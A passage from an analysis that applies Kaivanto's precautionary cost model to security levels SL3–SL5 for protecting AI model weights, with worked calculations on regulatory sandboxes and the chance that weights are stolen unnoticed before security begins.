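Kaivanto requires the costs to be finite. The model cannot settle a dispute between people who hold that no benefit could ever justify a risk to the public and people who hold that nothing could ever justify a limit on innovation, because both are in effect assigning an infinite cost. Whether precaution is justified also depends on the remedy, since each remedy has its own side effects and therefore its own K. SL3, SL4 and SL5 need separate calculations. A measure that passes must still be worth its direct cost, which K leaves out.

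Regulators can sometimes keep an activity in the amber zone by limiting its scale. Many run *regulatory sandboxes*, where a company tests a product under supervision, typically for about six months. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of the most general AI models but not for the models themselves. A sandbox could suit the security measures better than the models, because a trial enclave for one model limits the measures' side effects, just as a sandbox limits an invention's harm.

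### Thefts that nobody notices

The main weakness of waiting is that a thief may take the weights in the first year, and security added in the second would come too late to protect them. A developer that knew about the theft might decide not to add the security, but a capable state would try to leave no trace.

Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, someone has already stolen the weights unnoticed by the time the security starts. The security then prevents only a fraction 1 − *q* of the harm it was meant to prevent, while its side effects continue in full. With side effects of 0.08, preparing scores

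⅓ × [(1 − q) × 0.18 − 0.08] − 0.005

This reaches zero when (1 − *q*) × 0.18 = 0.095, so *q* is about 0.47. If the chance of an unnoticed theft is higher than about 47 per cent, the developer does better by doing nothing than by preparing.

With side effects this large, acting at once scores −0.04 even if it comes in time to stop the theft, so the result does not favour it. Irreversibility strengthens the case for early security only where the side effects are modest. With side effects of 0.03 and the same 47 per cent chance, preparing scores about +0.017 and acting at once +0.06, so the developer should act at once.

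A company that releases a new model every few months faces the calculation again with each one. A thief who took last year's weights does not have this year's, and open-weight models may soon match the old ones anyway. Security that arrives too late for one model can still protect its successor, as long as the thief has not kept a way into the network. That makes late security more valuable than the example suggests, and it gives a developer a reason to invest in detecting intrusions before deciding about SL5. Better detection lowers *q*, and if a theft happens, it lets the developer avoid the side effects of guarding a file that someone else already has.
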